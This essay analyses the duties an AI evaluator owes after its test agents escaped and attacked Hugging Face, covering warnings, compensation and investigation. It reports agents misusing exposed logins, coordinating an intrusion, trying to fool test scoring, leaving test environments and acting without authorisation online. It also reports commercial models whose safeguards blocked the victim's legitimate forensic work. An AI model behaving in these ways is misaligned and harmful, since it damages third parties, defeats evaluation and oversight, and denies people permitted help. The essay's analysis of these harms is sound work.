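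The holders of exposed logins are easy to overlook. Somebody's mistake had made their details public before any agent found them. A person who only noticed the details would owe the holders a warning at most, but OpenAI's agents used the logins, in some cases to store or pass on material from an attack, so an innocent person's account could have looked like the attacker's. In an update to its July statement, OpenAI (2026) mentions four accounts on four services in this incident, and a few more in other tests. It promises to notify the services but doesn't mention the account holders. OpenAI should at least have asked each service to warn them and confirm that it had done so.

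A warning also has to be accurate, because a company wrongly named as a victim may lose customers. In late July, Hugging Face revised its account to make clear that nobody had breached Modal, a company that rents out computing power (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The agents had instead used an unsecured application run by one of Modal's customers.

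OpenAI's plans cover detecting and stopping an escape in much more detail than telling its victims. The company intends to decide who coordinates notices to affected people, but it has set no deadline for sending them. A sensible rule would give evaluators a few hours to warn any organisation that an agent may have attacked. They would send the warning before they were certain and send corrections later. Laws that require reports to a government office wouldn't ensure that these organisations are warned.

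### Models that refused to help the victim

Hugging Face began its investigation with a record of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. It tried to analyse them with leading commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. This meant submitting real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked many of the requests. Hugging Face switched to Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

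The attacking models ran with reduced safeguards so that the test would be informative, while the victim's staff had to use models with safeguards fully on. A filter that avoids this imbalance is hard to design, because an attacker can also claim to be investigating an attack. Hugging Face itself wrote that the experience wasn't an argument against safeguards.

By 21 July, OpenAI had given Hugging Face access to its programme for verified security teams, whose members can use its models with fewer restrictions. This was useful for strengthening Hugging Face's defences, but it came eight days after the intrusion had ended, when the company had already begun its analysis with another model, GLM-5.2. Using OpenAI's models would also have meant sending OpenAI the records, which contained stolen passwords and keys. Hugging Face was glad that GLM-5.2 had let it keep the records on its own machines.

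Developers could instead verify the security teams of large online services in advance and run an emergency line that can approve a smaller organisation within an hour. An evaluator that tests a model with reduced safeguards has a particular reason to arrange this, because its own agents may cause the next emergency.

### An independent investigation

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, to examine what the agents had done. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the work. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers state that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

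Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another and 700 of them joined the attack. They also corrected OpenAI's first explanation, finding that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored so they could fool the scoring system, rather than to steal the answers. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed the main motive.

The investigation can't settle whether OpenAI met its duties. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, lists the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the breach and the quality of OpenAI's response among the matters outside the investigation's scope. Hugging Face and the public most need an independent judgment on these three matters. Wijk and colleagues also admit that their worry about discouraging companies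 from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

It would be better if the company that caused the harm didn't choose the scope of the investigation alone. The victim could help set the questions, and the evaluator could agree before any test to give an outside investigator the records. METR has since called for independent investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had counted 44 cases, not all of which hurt outsiders, in which agents from major developers had acted against their users' intentions, left a test environment or faked results.

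### Similar cases at Anthropic and AISI

The three incidents Anthropic found in its old records involved six test runs, four of which affected the same organisation, according to Anthropic's account quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic ran the tests with Irregular, the company whose system had found the flaws in Soft Serve. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test environment connected to the internet.

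Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so the models had more reason than OpenAI's agents to think their targets were part of the exercise. This makes their behaviour less alarming, but it does not change the effect on the organisations they broke into.

PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the break-ins, and that Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its findings. These organisations depended on the evaluator to discover the break-ins and tell them, whereas Hugging Face caught its intruder and could begin repairs without help. An evaluator therefore has a much stronger duty to search its logs for attacks on real systems than for flaws in other people's software.

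Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found transcripts suggesting internet access, according to SecurityBrief. That was the right response and contrasts with OpenAI's decision to continue on 27 June, though Anthropic had the advantage of knowing what had happened to Hugging Face. Anthropic also paused some other AI work and later resumed most of it with new safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) gives no figure for the cost.

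When a developer supplies the model and another company runs the test, each may assume that the other will warn the victims. Both should treat the warning as their own duty, since a victim loses little by being warned twice. They can determine which of them made the mistake after the victims have been warned.

In a test that AISI reported on 4 August, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It says that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so this was not a failure of isolation. An evaluator that gives an agent internet access and removes its safeguards is relying on the agent to stay within the limits of its task, unless the evaluator also restricts which addresses the agent can reach.

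### Repairing harm and rescuing strangers

A driver who knocks down a cyclist owes her more than a passer-by does. The passer-by should call an ambulance, because that takes little effort, and can then leave. If somebody else has already called one, he may have nothing to do. The driver must also pay for the broken bicycle and the cyclist's lost wages, even if this is expensive and other people have already helped.

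Hugging Face had already contained the intrusion and was repairing the damage when OpenAI contacted it. A duty of rescue alone would have required little of OpenAI by then. But because OpenAI's test had caused the harm, OpenAI also owed Hugging Face the cost of the work it had already done.

OpenAI could reply that such tests protect the public by showing which safeguards a model needs before release. That may justify running them, but it doesn't follow that Hugging Face should bear the cost. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin during a blizzard and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker does nothing wrong but still owes the owner for the furniture. The case for OpenAI paying is stronger, because it could have stopped the test and its survival wasn't at stake.

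Even careful evaluators will sometimes lose control of an agent. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water burst from a mill owner's new reservoir into a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had hired competent contractors and knew of no defect, but England's highest court held him liable because he had brought something dangerous onto his land and it had escaped. Courts have since narrowed the rule, and it may never apply to software. But it suits these tests well as a moral principle, because the evaluator chooses to run the model without safeguards, gains from the results, and is the only one who can control the risk.

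Courts often reduce compensation when victims have been careless, but some of the flaws in Hugging Face's systems were zero-days, which even a careful company can have. Hugging Face gained something by learning about the flaws and closing them. It hadn't asked anyone to find them, though, so that benefit shouldn't reduce what it is owed by much.

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI, and compares the incident to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988. Robert Morris, the student who wrote it, was convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He meant his program to enter other people's computers, though not to do so much damage, whereas nobody at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's. Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) notes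 that the law is unclear on whether an agent's acts count as its company's, but Hugging Face's claim to repair doesn't depend on the answer.

### Compensation

Medical research has dealt with accidental harm for much longer than AI testing has. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, calls for compensation and treatment for participants injured by a study. The European Union requires its members to have compensation systems for clinical trials, often based on insurance. American rules are weaker. If a study carries more than minimal risk, researchers must tell participants on the consent form whether compensation is available, but they don't have to offer any.

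The main argument for compensating people injured in medical trials without proof of fault is that they took a risk for everyone's benefit, so the unlucky ones shouldn't bear the harm alone. The argument is stronger for Hugging Face, which never agreed to take part. The cause of the harm is also often easier to prove. Doctors may struggle to tell a trial injury from the patient's existing illness, but Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions.

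On 25 July, after meeting OpenAI executives, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked the company to release details of the attack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, and its August technical report mentions no payment. OpenAI partly met the request for details by giving transcripts to METR and Redwood, but the public saw only extracts.

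The direct cost of the intrusion was probably far below $100 million. If 30 people had worked 60 hours a week for three weeks at $150 an hour, their time would have cost $810,000. Outside investigators, new equipment and lost customers would add to that. OpenAI owed Hugging Face compensation for losses of this kind. The rest of Delangue's request was for a contribution to everyone's security, which OpenAI may have good reasons to make but doesn't owe to Hugging Face as a victim.

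A small evaluator might be unable to pay even the direct cost. In 2006, six men in a London drug trial became dangerously ill within hours of taking an experimental medicine called TGN1412. Its German developer, TeGenero, soon became insolvent, and had reportedly insured the trial for only £2 million. A university group testing a powerful model could likewise harm people it can't fully compensate. The developer that supplies the model without safeguards should therefore agree in advance to cover harm to outsiders, or pay for insurance that does. The contract should let victims claim directly, so that they needn't wait while the developer and the evaluator argue over fault.
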